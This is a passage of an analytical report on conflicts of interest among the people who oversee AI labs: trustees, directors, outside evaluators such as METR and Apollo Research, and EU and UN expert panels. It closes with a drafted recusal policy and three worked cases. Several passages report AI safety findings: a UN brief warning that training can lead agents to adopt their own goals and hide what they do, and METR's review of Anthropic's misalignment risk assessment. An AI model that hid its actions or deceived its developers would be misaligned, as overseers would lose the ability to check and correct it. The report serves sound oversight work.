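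The opposing argument concerns his duties rather than money. One of his grantees could have campaigned for a good law that hurt Anthropic, and as a director he would still have owed loyalty to the company. He would also have known things about Anthropic's plans that his grantees and their opponents did not. On balance, he had a potential conflict of duties that would have become an actual one whenever a grant affected the company. Recusing himself from those grants might have been enough, though a policy funder on a leading lab's board might have had to do so fairly often.

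### The changes of 2026

In January 2026 Anthropic announced that Cuéllar was joining the trust and that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms. Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, stayed until August, when he became the company's first chief global affairs officer, as Dastin (2026) reported in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*.

A trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to go easy on it. As under section 208, the important date is when Cuéllar and Anthropic started talking about a job, not when he resigned. In April the trust put Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, on Anthropic's board, and in July it appointed Bernanke. If the talks had begun by then, Cuéllar should have stayed out of those choices.

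*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) and The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) don't date the talks. Neither suggests that Stubbs traded his vote for the post.

A trust could require its trustees to report any job talks with the company within a day or two and to stop voting until the talks end. A stricter rule would bar trustees from working for the company for a year after they leave the trust. The stricter rule would protect the trust's reputation, but it might deter mid-career candidates and keep the company from hiring people who understand its mission well. The reporting rule is so light a burden that it is hard to argue against.

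Stubbs, who joined in October, had been an adviser to Harvard's largest faculty and had helped it secure access to AI models, including Anthropic's Claude. The Harvard Crimson reported that Harvard had announced the end of that role less than three weeks before he became a trustee. He remains on the faculty's committee on generative AI. Stubbs referred the newspaper's questions to Anthropic.

His conflict is mainly at Harvard. He is paid to oversee Anthropic, so he should leave the discussion if his committee there compares Claude with a rival's product. He could still help write general guidance on how students use AI. The sums may be significant, since Harvard plans to spend part of a $150 million research investment on computing and wider access to commercial models.

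Stubbs, one of Anthropic's trustees, is also linked to the company through his employer, Harvard. Cuéllar, an Anthropic executive, has sat on the Harvard Corporation, the university's highest governing body, since 2019. Stubbs's tie is weaker than those of the Stanford professors in the Oracle case, because he isn't investigating Cuéllar and the trust does not hire executives. It would become awkward if the trust had to assess Cuéllar's lobbying.

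Bernanke's outside ties look minor by comparison. But Anthropic expects him to help with its economic research, and a trustee who has helped with a study isn't the best person to judge whether the company presented it fairly.

The new appointments have changed the trust's expertise as well as its connections. Anthropic's registration statement lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of the four current trustees has made a career of it. Mowshowitz writes that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". A trustee who can't evaluate a technical argument about a model's risks may have to rely on the company's own staff, a dependence that conflict of interest forms don't cover.

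Anthropic responds that AI raises more than technical problems. Daniela Amodei said that Bernanke's judgment would help the company anticipate how AI affects workers and economies. She praised Stubbs for following evidence even when it went against the prevailing view in his field, a useful habit for someone who has to question experts. The trustees can also ask the company for resources, which they could presumably use to hire technical advisers.

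Neither side says much about the trade-off between trustees' knowledge of AI risk and their independence from donors. Economists and physicists from outside the field are less likely to depend on the few donors who pay for AI safety work. The first group of trustees knew more about AI risk but had closer ties to those donors. The trust could use its vacant fifth seat to add a safety specialist and still keep people with such ties in the minority.

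### A married couple and a brother

Daniela Amodei is Anthropic's president and chairs its board. Her brother Dario is the chief executive and also one of the seven directors. Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, has worked on the company's safety strategy since January 2025. By then he had left Open Philanthropy, so he could no longer approve grants to trustees' employers.

Hiring a relative isn't improper in itself, and Karnofsky had worked on AI risk for years. The usual precaution would be to keep both Amodeis out of decisions about his pay and promotion. With a full board, that would leave five directors, four of them chosen by the trust.

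It is harder to keep the family out of decisions about his work than out of decisions about his salary. Suppose he recommends a safety plan that a director thinks is too lax. The director must then criticise the plan in front of the author's wife, who is chairing the meeting, and his brother-in-law, who runs the company. Giving him another manager wouldn't help, because everyone at Anthropic ultimately answers to the chief executive. The board could instead ask a director chosen by the trust to chair its discussions of his proposals, and let the other directors meet without either Amodei before they vote.

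### The chief executive's votes on charities' shares

Rijo reports from the exhibits to the registration statement that Dario Amodei also votes shares owned by two charities. He holds irrevocable proxies, which are permissions to vote that the owner can't withdraw, so the charities can't use those votes to oppose him.

A charity has reasons to accept this. It needs money for its programmes and may not want to take sides in a company's disputes. A founder may also give sooner, and give more, if a donation doesn't reduce his influence. The objection is that a charity's directors have a duty to protect its assets, and here they can't vote against a decision that they think will make the shares less valuable. To avoid the loss, they would have to sell the shares, if the terms of the gift allow it.

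The proxies probably make little difference to ordinary votes, which the founders already control. A charity holding 1% of the Class A shares would have about 0.5% of the general vote. But if the founders disagreed and their Class F votes followed the Class A result, the same holding would in effect count for 1%. The proxies would then give one founder extra weight in a dispute with the other six.

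## Safety advisors, outside evaluators and public expert panels

Trustees and directors who can't judge a model's dangers themselves have to rely on the lab's staff, safety advisors or outside evaluators. Governments also appoint expert panels. Most advisors, evaluators and panel members have no vote at the lab and owe it no duty of loyalty, so stockholders can't sue them for favouring someone else. They answer mainly to whoever hired or appointed them.

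If a committee plans to release a model unless an outside evaluator finds a serious danger, the choice of tests may matter more than any member's vote. Evaluators with a conflict of interest therefore have to recuse themselves well before the vote. They should not choose the tests, interpret the results or edit the report, and a lab can write that into their contract.

### Free evaluations and paid ones

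METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI, accepts no money from AI companies. Apollo Research, which also tests advanced models, generally asks its clients to pay a market rate.

| | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Payment from labs | None, but labs provide free use of their models | Market-rate fees, which may not depend on the result |
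| Other money | Donations, and a contract with the European AI Office | No separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate |
| Gifts from lab employees | Refused | Not covered in its published summary |
| Staff with a financial interest in a lab | Not covered in its published summary | Recused from evaluating that lab |
| Conflicts that remain | Disclosed in the report concerned | Not covered in its published summary |

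Charging the lab has some advantages, because the company that benefits from the test pays for it and everyone can see the financial tie. Apollo's ban on fees that depend on the result removes the most direct incentive to favor the lab, but an evaluator may still want the next contract. For example, an evaluator that spends $5 million a year and charges $500,000 per evaluation would lose income equal to 40% of its annual spending if it lost four contracts.

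METR avoids that problem but still depends on the labs. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that several labs give it continuing free access for research, even when it isn't conducting a particular evaluation, and METR calls the free usage "significant". A register should list this usage at the price other customers pay, because $1 million of it would equal 10% of a $10 million budget even though no cash changed hands. A lab could also refuse access to an unreleased model, and no donor could replace that access. METR ran its early pilots on GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements and had no right to publish what it found.

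As published, Apollo's recusal rule would let an employee who owns shares in one lab evaluate that lab's main rival, even though a bad result for the rival could raise the value of those shares. The FDA checks its advisors for ties to competing firms, and outside evaluators could do the same for their staff.

In January 2026, Apollo Research announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, a charity that handles money for other projects, to become a public benefit corporation. Such a company can sell shares, so Apollo's ban on investments from the organisations it evaluates becomes more important. The published ban does not mention investors who own shares in those organisations.

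The research group Epoch AI publishes a list of its paid work, which includes model evaluations for xAI in 2025, a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024 and a software benchmark for METR in 2025. Readers can therefore see that METR, another evaluator, has paid Epoch, a tie they might not have thought to ask about. Adding each client's share of Epoch's yearly income would show how much the ties matter.

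### Donors with a stake in the labs

An evaluator that refuses a lab's money can still have ties to the lab's investors. METR's donors include individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, several large foundations, and funders who follow the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That fund organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant to Apollo that ties it to Dustin Moskovitz, another Anthropic investor.

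The formula for a charity's income, *g* × *a* × *r*, also applies to an evaluator's income. If a donor provides 5% of an evaluator's budget and holds a third of his assets in a lab's stock, a 30% fall in the stock would reduce the budget by 0.5%. If he provided half the budget, the reduction would be 5%. METR could help readers judge this exposure by publishing the percentage of its budget that each large donor provides.

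Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. METR avoids one possible source of closer ties because it can't accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading AI companies. This restriction could mean giving up a great deal of money after Anthropic's listing. It probably also covers a foundation whose gifts a lab's chief executive directs, but perhaps not a former employee who still owns shares.

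An evaluator's secrecy can make conflicts of interest harder to spot. In a post on how it protects confidential information, METR (2026) says it sorts information, including details of funding and relationships with labs, into six levels of confidentiality. There are good reasons for this, such as protecting a lab's unreleased model. But whoever assigns staff to an evaluation needs to know if a donation is pending or a colleague is talking to the lab about a job. At least one person at an evaluator should have access to information about all such ties and check it before each assignment.

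### Why METR's independence matters

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on catastrophic risks from its models. METR's October *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim that the risk from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

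Readers can check some of this reasoning, but not METR's view that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because that view drew on examples withheld from the public version. They have to trust METR on that point, so they have good reason to ask who pays it and what it would lose by offending Anthropic.

The criticism in the review is some evidence of independence, but not proof, because an evaluator could be too lenient on the main question and tough on smaller ones, or could exaggerate a danger to please donors who worry about AI. METR's handling of an earlier review is more useful evidence. METR (2026) assessed the part of Anthropic's February report on the risk of models automating research, and expected Anthropic to change the public version. It published its original and updated reviews, with an appendix on how they differed, so readers could see whether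 METR had softened its judgment after dealing with the company.

A second evaluator with the same access but different donors would be a stronger check. If both evaluators reached the same conclusion from the withheld examples, one donor's influence would be less likely to explain it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An outside evaluator also depends on what the lab's employees are willing to tell it. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that involved contact with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face, and METR had published a detailed report in late August.

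Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI systems. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing materials. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The researchers also fear that the company's statements about the dismissals will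 discourage others from disagreeing openly.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR and still have shared something he should not have, but OpenAI has not said what that was. Either way, employees who saw what happened may now tell evaluators less, and the evaluators may not know what was left out.

A written agreement could reduce this risk. Before an investigation starts, the lab and the evaluator could name the employees who may talk to each other, list what they may share, and choose someone outside management to settle disputes. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could settle them, since it oversees the company's investigation of the incident. If the lab dismisses or reassigns one of the evaluator's contacts, the evaluator should also be free to report that without taking a position on why.

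### Disclosure rules for the EU and UN panels

Public panels don't need a lab's permission to publish, but their members have outside jobs too. The EU's AI Act set up a scientific panel to advise on the most capable AI models, and a 2025 implementing regulation governs how it works. The Act requires the panel's experts to be independent of any AI provider and to declare their interests publicly. A researcher whose institute relied on a lab investor's foundation might still count as independent, because the foundation is not a provider. The public declaration would then be the main protection, provided it covered the institute's funders.

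The UN's expert panel on AI has 40 members, who assess research but make no rules. They are unpaid, according to the UN's *Open Call for Candidates*. Most therefore need income from elsewhere, which makes their employers' funding more relevant to conflicts of interest.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest when they are nominated, and members to keep disclosing them. These can include financial, professional and personal interests. An earlier UN draft (2025) only encouraged disclosure, but it explicitly covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The final text leaves more room to dispute what counts as a conflict.

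The resolution does not require the UN to publish the declarations, and it has no rule on recusal. The Council on Foreign Relations says the resolution is vague because governments failed to agree on more detailed principles. By contrast, the UN-backed scientific panels on climate change and biodiversity each have a plenary of member states that decides such rules.

The resolution also allows no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation. This prevents one university from filling the panel, but as on a standards committee, members from different institutions can still have the same funder.

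The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had proposed a stricter rule that would keep anyone with direct ties to industry or government off the panel's expert committee. The UN could perhaps have been this selective, since it received more than 2,600 applications, or about 65 for each seat, according to its *FAQ*. But not all the applicants would have been suitable, and the rule would have excluded people with practical experience of building AI. It would still have allowed someone whose salary came from a donor with lab shares, because that tie is indirect.

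Some UN members worry more about panelists' ties to governments than about their ties to labs. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, Ukraine's representative objected to the Russian nominee, according to the UN. He said the nominee helped to manage a leading state-owned bank and called this a potential conflict of interest.

### The allegations about the UN panel

On 21 September 2026 the UN panel published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face incident. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the findings. The panel concluded that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do.

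Four days later, the British news outlet Byline Times alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Ahmed (2026) is headlined *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*. The word "conflicts" can describe a member who declared a tie and stepped aside, which would follow the UN's rules, or one who declared nothing and helped write the brief, which would break them.

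The brief itself is weak evidence of bias in favour of those donors. A report that blamed only OpenAI might help an investor in Anthropic, but criticism of training methods that other labs also use could hurt both companies.

The UN's general position is that disclosure and service in a personal capacity help keep the panel impartial. It also says the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, reports that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on precautions where necessary, including recusal. If so, the UN could answer much of the criticism by listing which members stayed out of which parts of the brief and why.

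Critics had asked for more openness before the Byline Times report. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but had not disclosed how much each gave or on what conditions. They also found no published declarations from individual members, but stressed that this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel.

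Tucker and colleagues compared three ways of handling declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' forms in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps the forms confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues prefer a searchable database for the UN panel, along with a standing committee and recusal rules. The combination makes sense because outsiders could look for omissions while the committee dealt with known ties.

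They were also concerned that the panel relied heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them, even though it had warned that developers often assess their own systems. Declarations of interests would not fix this, but a report could mark whether each result came from a lab, an evaluator with free access, or someone with neither tie.

### One expert in several posts

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the EU panel and has chaired the International AI Safety Report, which the UK government commissioned. As chair, he had authority over the report's scope and choice of writers. Kahl, a commentator, asks who checks how such roles affect one another, but stresses that he is questioning the institutions and not accusing Bengio of anything.

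In April 2025 the UK gave notice of a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the research institute Bengio founded. The government's reason was that the report needed staff who answered to its chair, and Mila could employ them. Officials prepared the conflict assessment that procurement law requires. When a member of the House of Lords asked the government to publish it or a summary, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that the assessment existed.

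Bengio also joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute. The fund later awarded up to £697,756 over 21 months to LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, for a project he leads. The government said the board has no role in choosing grants, and that the money goes to LawZero and not to Bengio personally. Keeping advisors out of grant decisions is an important safeguard, but an advisor can also help a grantee by shaping a programme's priorities before anyone applies. The government did not answer when asked what interests board members had declared or whether anyone had stepped aside.

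The UN's *Panel Members* lists Bengio as co-president of LawZero. To assess this tie, an outsider would also need to know LawZero's main funders and which of the panel's topics affect those funders. Each institution that appoints Bengio could ask for the same list of posts and funders and check it against the job it wants him to do, without having to supervise the other institutions.

### Who should pay for independent review?

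Every major source of money creates some kind of tie:

| Source | What the reviewer could lose | Likely direction of any bias |
|---|---|---|
| The lab under review | The next contract, or access | Towards leniency |
| Donors who own lab shares | A grant, or future gifts if the shares fall | Unclear, since the donor may favour caution |
| Governments | A budget, contract or appointment | Towards the government's policy or its country's companies |

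Mixing funding sources can help, because no single funder can then threaten most of the budget. METR does this to some extent, with private donors, support from the UK's AI Security Institute and a European contract.

A pooled fund combines contributions before anyone decides how to spend them. Tucker and colleagues suggest one for the UN panel, so that no government's money pays for a particular report. A pool for evaluating labs could take money from the labs, with an independent body choosing the evaluators. Its weakness is that contributors may be able to leave. If five labs paid in a total of $50 million a year and one supplied $20 million, that lab could cut the fund by 40% by withdrawing. Compulsory payments, or commitments several years in advance, would make a threat to withdraw less useful.

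A third party could also set the fee, which would stop a lab from rewarding a lenient evaluator with a generous price. Financial auditing uses a limited version of this idea. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, a 2002 US law created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, funded by a compulsory fee on those companies. The companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the law protects only the inspectors' income from pressure.

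Random assignment takes the choice of evaluator away from the lab. Suppose four groups can do a particular evaluation and one is known to be lenient. A lab that chooses its own evaluator can hire the lenient group every time, but a random draw has only a 25% chance of selecting it. The body making the draw should first exclude any group with a serious conflict, though the assignment is no longer random if only one group remains.

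The best evidence for these reforms comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment there. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Others rechecked a sample of these auditors' readings, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accuracy.

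Under the ordinary system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Under the new one, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment introduced several changes together, so it does not show how much random assignment or pooled payment would achieve alone.

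The results may not carry over fully to AI. Engineers can compare measurements of the same chimney, but whether a model would deceive its developers is a judgment on which honest evaluators can disagree. A few groups also do most AI evaluations, and each may need weeks to learn a lab's systems. Rechecking is probably the easiest part to copy. A lab could let a second group, chosen by someone other than the lab, repeat a random tenth of the tests, and agree in advance that both groups may publish any differences in their results.

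## Writing a policy and applying it to three cases

A trustee, an outside evaluator and the director of a foundation could all depend on the same donor but would face different conflict of interest rules. A lab that writes one policy for all its overseers has to choose among those rules. The table compares the rules for FDA advisory committees, US charitable foundations and ANSI-accredited standards bodies.

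| | Medical committees | Foundations | Standards bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose interests count | The member's, and those of a spouse, minor children, business partners, employers and organisations the member helps to run | Those of directors, officers, large donors, their close relatives and companies they largely own | Those of the member's employer, or of whoever pays for the member to attend |
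| Threshold | $15,000 of shares in the companies directly involved; generally no waiver above $50,000 | None for deals with a private foundation; a fair price at a public charity | One-third of the seats for any category on a safety standard |
| Default response | Recusal | A ban at private foundations; elsewhere, leaving for the debate and vote | Taking part, within the category's limit |
| Who decides | Agency officials | Directors without an interest | The standards developer, with an appeal to ANSI |
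| What the public can see | Waivers, usually 15 days before the meeting | A yearly tax return | Voters' names and categories, on request |
| Penalty | Up to one year in prison, or five if wilful | A tax on the deal | A lost appeal, or damages in an antitrust suit |

These differences mostly follow from what each body does. The FDA wants impartial advice about one product, so it removes people who could gain from the answer. Foundation rules protect the foundation's assets. A standards committee negotiates between groups that the result will affect, so it admits them but limits their votes.

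A lab does all of these things, so it could use the FDA's approach for decisions about a particular model or company, the foundations' approach for grants, and the standards bodies' approach for picking members of a large advisory panel. Someone who sits on two of these bodies might not know which approach applies, so the policy should make recusal the default when that is unclear.

Company directors must also meet the stock exchange's tests and comply with state law. Weil's *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026), a law firm's chart of federal and exchange rules, leaves out state requirements on directors' independence, so a lab using a checklist like this needs to look those up separately.

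### The order of decisions

Whoever applies the policy can work through five questions:

1. Does the overseer, a close relative or an employer have a tie to anyone the decision could help or harm?
2. Is the tie material to this decision?
3. Can someone else do the overseer's part?
4. What is the mildest response that would satisfy a reasonable outsider?
5. Who records the answer, and where?

The register should answer the first question, if overseers update it before each meeting. The second needs default figures. A lab could treat a household's shares as material if they exceed the federal limits. It could start a closer review when the lab, its founders and its main investors together supply more than 5% of the revenue of an overseer's charity. A pending grant application would be material to any decision in which the people considering the application have a stake. A funder that supplies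 more than 25% of the budget of an overseer's employer would also be material if the funder has money at stake in the decision or has campaigned on it. The 25% figure has no precedent in the rules above, but it matches the top band suggested for public disclosure.

The lab should settle the second question before the third. Federal officials weigh the need for an expert against the conflict in a single step, which makes it tempting to call a serious conflict small because the expert is useful. If the lab answers the questions separately, its record might state that the conflict was serious and that the lab approached four other people, who all declined. An outsider can check this account and may know of another suitable person.

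The order also rules out forgiving a conflict afterwards. The Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016) explains that federal employees with a disqualifying interest must stay out unless an exemption applies or they first obtain a waiver. A lab should also require the waiver first, because colleagues who have already reached a decision with someone's help have a reason to find that the person's tie didn't matter.

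Many policies require recusal without defining it. A clause like this would close most of the gaps:

> An overseer with a material tie to a decision receives no papers about it, leaves before the discussion starts, does not vote, and does not raise it privately with colleagues or staff. The other overseers may send the recused overseer written questions, and the minutes include the answers.

### Case A: a trustee whose charity gets money from the lab's fund

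At a hypothetical lab, the trustees vote on major model releases. One trustee is also the salaried head of a charity with $40 million in yearly revenue, $3 million of which comes from the lab's public benefit fund. She sits on the committee that awards the fund's grants, and her charity has applied for another $3 million in the next round.

The fund supplies 7.5% of her charity's revenue. The company rules in the table below apply to directors, so their results assume that the lab has extended them to her.

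| Rule | Model release | The fund's next grants |
|---|---|---|
| Section 208, the federal conflict law | She could probably take part, because the effect on her charity is indirect | She must stay out of her charity's application |
| IRS sample policy | Does not cover it | She may present her charity's case, then leaves |
| Nasdaq | Not independent, since $3 million exceeds 5% of revenue ($2 million) | The same |
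| New York Stock Exchange | Can be independent, but the company must disclose the gift | The same |

The exchanges disagree because Nasdaq counts a gift much like any other payment, while the New York Stock Exchange requires disclosure and leaves the judgment to the board. Neither test depends on the decision being made, which is why the last two rows show the same answer twice.

To meet Nasdaq's limit, her charity would have to reduce the grant it accepts to about $1.94 million. A $2 million grant would still be too large, because the charity's total revenue would fall to $39 million, and 5% of that is $1.95 million.

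The grants are the easier decision, but she needs to do more than leave the room when the committee discusses her own charity's application. Suppose the fund has $30 million for the round and 15 charities have each asked for $3 million, so ten can win. If she helps to reject five of the other 14, her charity gets its grant even though she was never present when it was discussed. She should stay out of the whole round, or at least out of every application that competes with her charity's. She could still share her knowledge of the field by answering the committee's questions in writing.

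For the release decision, we can use the formula for a charity's income to roughly estimate what her charity could lose through the share price. If a delay cut the lab's stock by 10%, and the fund holds only that stock and gives away a fixed fraction of its assets, her charity would lose 0.075 × 1 × 0.1, or 0.75% of its revenue. A charity of this size could probably absorb that loss of $300,000. But if the fund's managers resented her vote, they could refuse the new grant, which is worth ten times as much.

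The mildest adequate response is to change the timing. If the fund decides on her charity's application before the trustees consider the release, and commits the money in a contract it can't cancel, the managers can no longer punish her vote by withholding that grant. She may still feel grateful, or hope for another grant in three years, so her colleagues should see the figures. With those precautions she could reasonably vote on the release.

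If the release can't wait and the application is still pending, she should step aside, even though section 208 probably wouldn't require it. The other option is for her charity to withdraw the application. That seems harsh on the people the charity helps, who have no part in the conflict, and a lab should not press a trustee to choose it.

### Case B: a donor, a spouse and a rival's shares

A member of a lab's safety committee runs a research group with a budget of $2 million a year. One donor provides $1.5 million of it, or 75%, and also funds campaigns for AI regulation. The member's spouse owns $200,000 of shares in a publicly traded rival lab. The committee has to decide whether to halt a release.

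The couple should sell all the spouse's shares. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a household may hold up to $25,000 across all the companies that a specific matter affects, including competitors. The spouse holds $200,000, which is also four times the $50,000 above which the FDA generally won't consider a waiver. Selling $175,000 would bring the holding down to the limit, but a small rise in the share price would push it back over.

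If the spouse paid $50,000 for shares now worth $200,000 and owes 20% tax on the gain, selling them would cost the couple $30,000. The lab could offer to cover the tax if it published the payment. If the spouse refuses to sell, the member would have to stay out of any decision that could help or hurt the rival. For a safety committee that means nearly every release, so it would make more sense for the member to give up the seat.

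The donor is the harder problem because none of the rules clearly applies. Section 208 treats the research group's finances as the member's own, because the group employs the member, but halting a release wouldn't directly change the group's income. ANSI would probably classify the member by the group and not by its donor. Yet the donor's money is probably a greater influence than the household's shares. If the group spends $250,000 per researcher, six of its eight jobs depend on the grant, while a 10% rise in the rival's shares would bring the household $20,000.

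So the rules are strictest about what is probably the smaller interest, though there are decent reasons for this. Shares have a public price, and an owner can usually sell them in a day. A grant's influence depends on what the donor would do after an unwelcome decision, which officials can only guess. Federal rules also protect political views, and a rule aimed at donors who campaign could easily become a rule against their opinions.

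The committee should look at what the donor has done about the decision in question:

| Decision | Response, once the couple has sold the shares |
|---|---|
| A release on which the donor has taken no position | The member takes part; colleagues know the 75% figure, and a second expert repeats the main analysis |
| A release that the donor's campaign opposes by name | Recusal, with written answers to technical questions |
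| The lab's position on a bill the donor is campaigning for | Recusal |

A person who gets 75% of a budget from one donor may already know the donor's position and feel pressure without hearing it from the donor, which is the reason for the second expert in the first row. But excluding such members from every release would exclude many researchers who take no money from labs, and the lab might replace them with people who do. A grant that the donor can't cancel for three years would reduce the pressure, at least until the renewal.

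In this case a halt would please the donor and might also raise the value of the rival's shares. The committee still has to decide on recusal before it knows anyone's view. A colleague might feel that the ties stop mattering if the member argues for going ahead, but letting the member take part for that reason would in effect let them vote only one way.

### Case C: shares with a pledge attached

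An advisor left a lab two years ago and kept shares that are now worth $600,000. He has promised publicly to donate 80% of them, but nothing obliges him to. He now works at a university and has joined an outside panel of 12. The panel will evaluate his former employer's newest model, then recommend testing requirements for all large labs.

If he keeps his promise, $480,000 will go to charity and he will have $120,000. Until then he owns the full $600,000, and a 10% rise in the price adds $60,000 to his wealth. The register should show the full amount, with the pledge in a note.

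Even if the pledge were binding, he would keep shares worth eight times the $15,000 that federal rules allow in a company directly involved. He would have to give away 97.5% of the shares to reach that limit. A separate limit of $25,000 in any one company applies to the testing requirements, and he would exceed that too.

The rules differ more in this case than in the other two. A federal agency would keep him out of both tasks. Nasdaq would not disqualify a director for holding the company's own shares. It is mainly concerned with directors' independence from the company's managers, and owning shares gives a director a good reason to supervise those managers. A standards committee would expect its members to have a stake, and ANSI would normally classify him by his university post.

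The same $600,000 can therefore be disqualifying, harmless or unremarkable, depending on his role. An evaluator's job is closest to an FDA advisor's, so the federal answer fits the evaluation best. The panel might want to hear from people with a stake in the testing requirements, so it could reasonably let him give written evidence, with his holding printed beside it, but not draft the requirements or vote on them.

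He could also end the conflict by donating $480,000 of shares now and selling the rest before the evaluation starts. The charity should be one he doesn't help run, or its shares could count as his. If the lab is still private, or a lock-up (a temporary ban on sales after a listing) prevents him from selling, he should not work on the evaluation.

He might object that he never meant to profit, and that the rule treats a generous person like a speculator. It does, because the panel can verify a transfer but not his intentions. By excluding him, the panel would also lose his knowledge of how his old employer runs its tests. It could ask him to explain those methods to the 11 others before they begin, as long as he respects his duty of confidentiality and doesn't see their results.

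### When too few people are left to decide

Recusal works only if enough other people remain to make the decision. According to Kahn, two of the five seats on Anthropic's trust were empty for about two months before Chris Stubbs joined in October.

Suppose a trust with five seats and one vacancy has two recusals. Two trustees are left, and whether they can act depends on how the trust defines a quorum:

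| Quorum rule | Trustees needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all five seats, not counting recused trustees | 3 | No decision |
| Majority of the four serving trustees, not counting recused trustees | 3 | No decision |
| Majority of all five seats, counting recused trustees | 3 | The remaining two can decide if they agree |
| Majority of trustees without a conflict | 2 | The remaining two can decide if they agree |

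The third rule resembles Delaware's rule for company directors, but the Charity Commission's guidance for charities in England and Wales rules it out. Under the last two rules, each remaining trustee has a veto. A veto may be acceptable for blocking a risky release, but it gives one person a lot of power over who sits on a company's board.

A vacancy makes it much more likely that recusals will leave a trust with too few voting members. If a trust needs three voting members, and each trustee independently has to recuse from 30% of decisions, a trust with five trustees will fall short about 16% of the time and a trust with four about 35% of the time. These figures understate the risk when two trustees' employers share a donor, since those trustees will often have to recuse together.

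Where the chief executive breaks board ties, as at Anthropic before its listing, a deadlock among the trustees also gives him or her more power. If recusals leave the trust unable to agree on a director, the seat stays empty and the board is more likely to tie. The policy should therefore state in advance what happens when too few people can vote. For a release, the lab could wait up to a fixed number of days while it finds a substitute. For an election, the trust could choose from a shortlist it approved before the conflict arose.

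Board committees can be even smaller. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (a Reuters story from October) reports that the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board had two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. If either had to step aside, only one member would be left to advise the board on safety.

The best remedy is to fill the empty seats. The next best option is for a trust to appoint two alternates each year whose employers have different main funders from those of the serving trustees. Alternates would need access to confidential information and enough pay to keep up with it, and someone who votes only twice a year may still know too little. As a last resort, the trust could grant a waiver to the trustee with the weakest conflict and publish the reasons, but it should not do this to avoid recruiting.

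### Who enforces the policy

Someone has to check the register and tell powerful people to leave the room. An ordinary employee would find that difficult, so the lab needs an independent conflicts officer. The officer could serve a fixed term of perhaps four years and have a budget for outside lawyers. Only overseers with no executive post should be able to appoint or dismiss the officer.

Anthropic's officer should report to the board's audit committee, which Nasdaq requires to be independent even at a controlled company. In many companies the officer would report to the nominating and governance committee, but Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. KSL reports that Anthropic used the exemption for controlled companies to put her there. This is lawful, but an officer who reported to the committee would answer partly to an executive whom the board supervises.

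For each conflict, the minutes should record the tie, the answers to the five questions, when the person left and rejoined the meeting, and who voted. Writing only "Ms X abstained" is not enough, because a reader can't tell whether she argued for one side before the vote.

Once a year, an outside auditor should compare the register with the lab's payments and funders' published grants. A lab may have only about 20 overseers, so the auditor can check all of them and sample the meetings. If a conflicted person improperly stayed for the discussion in one meeting out of ten, a random sample of 20 meetings would include at least one such case about 88% of the time.

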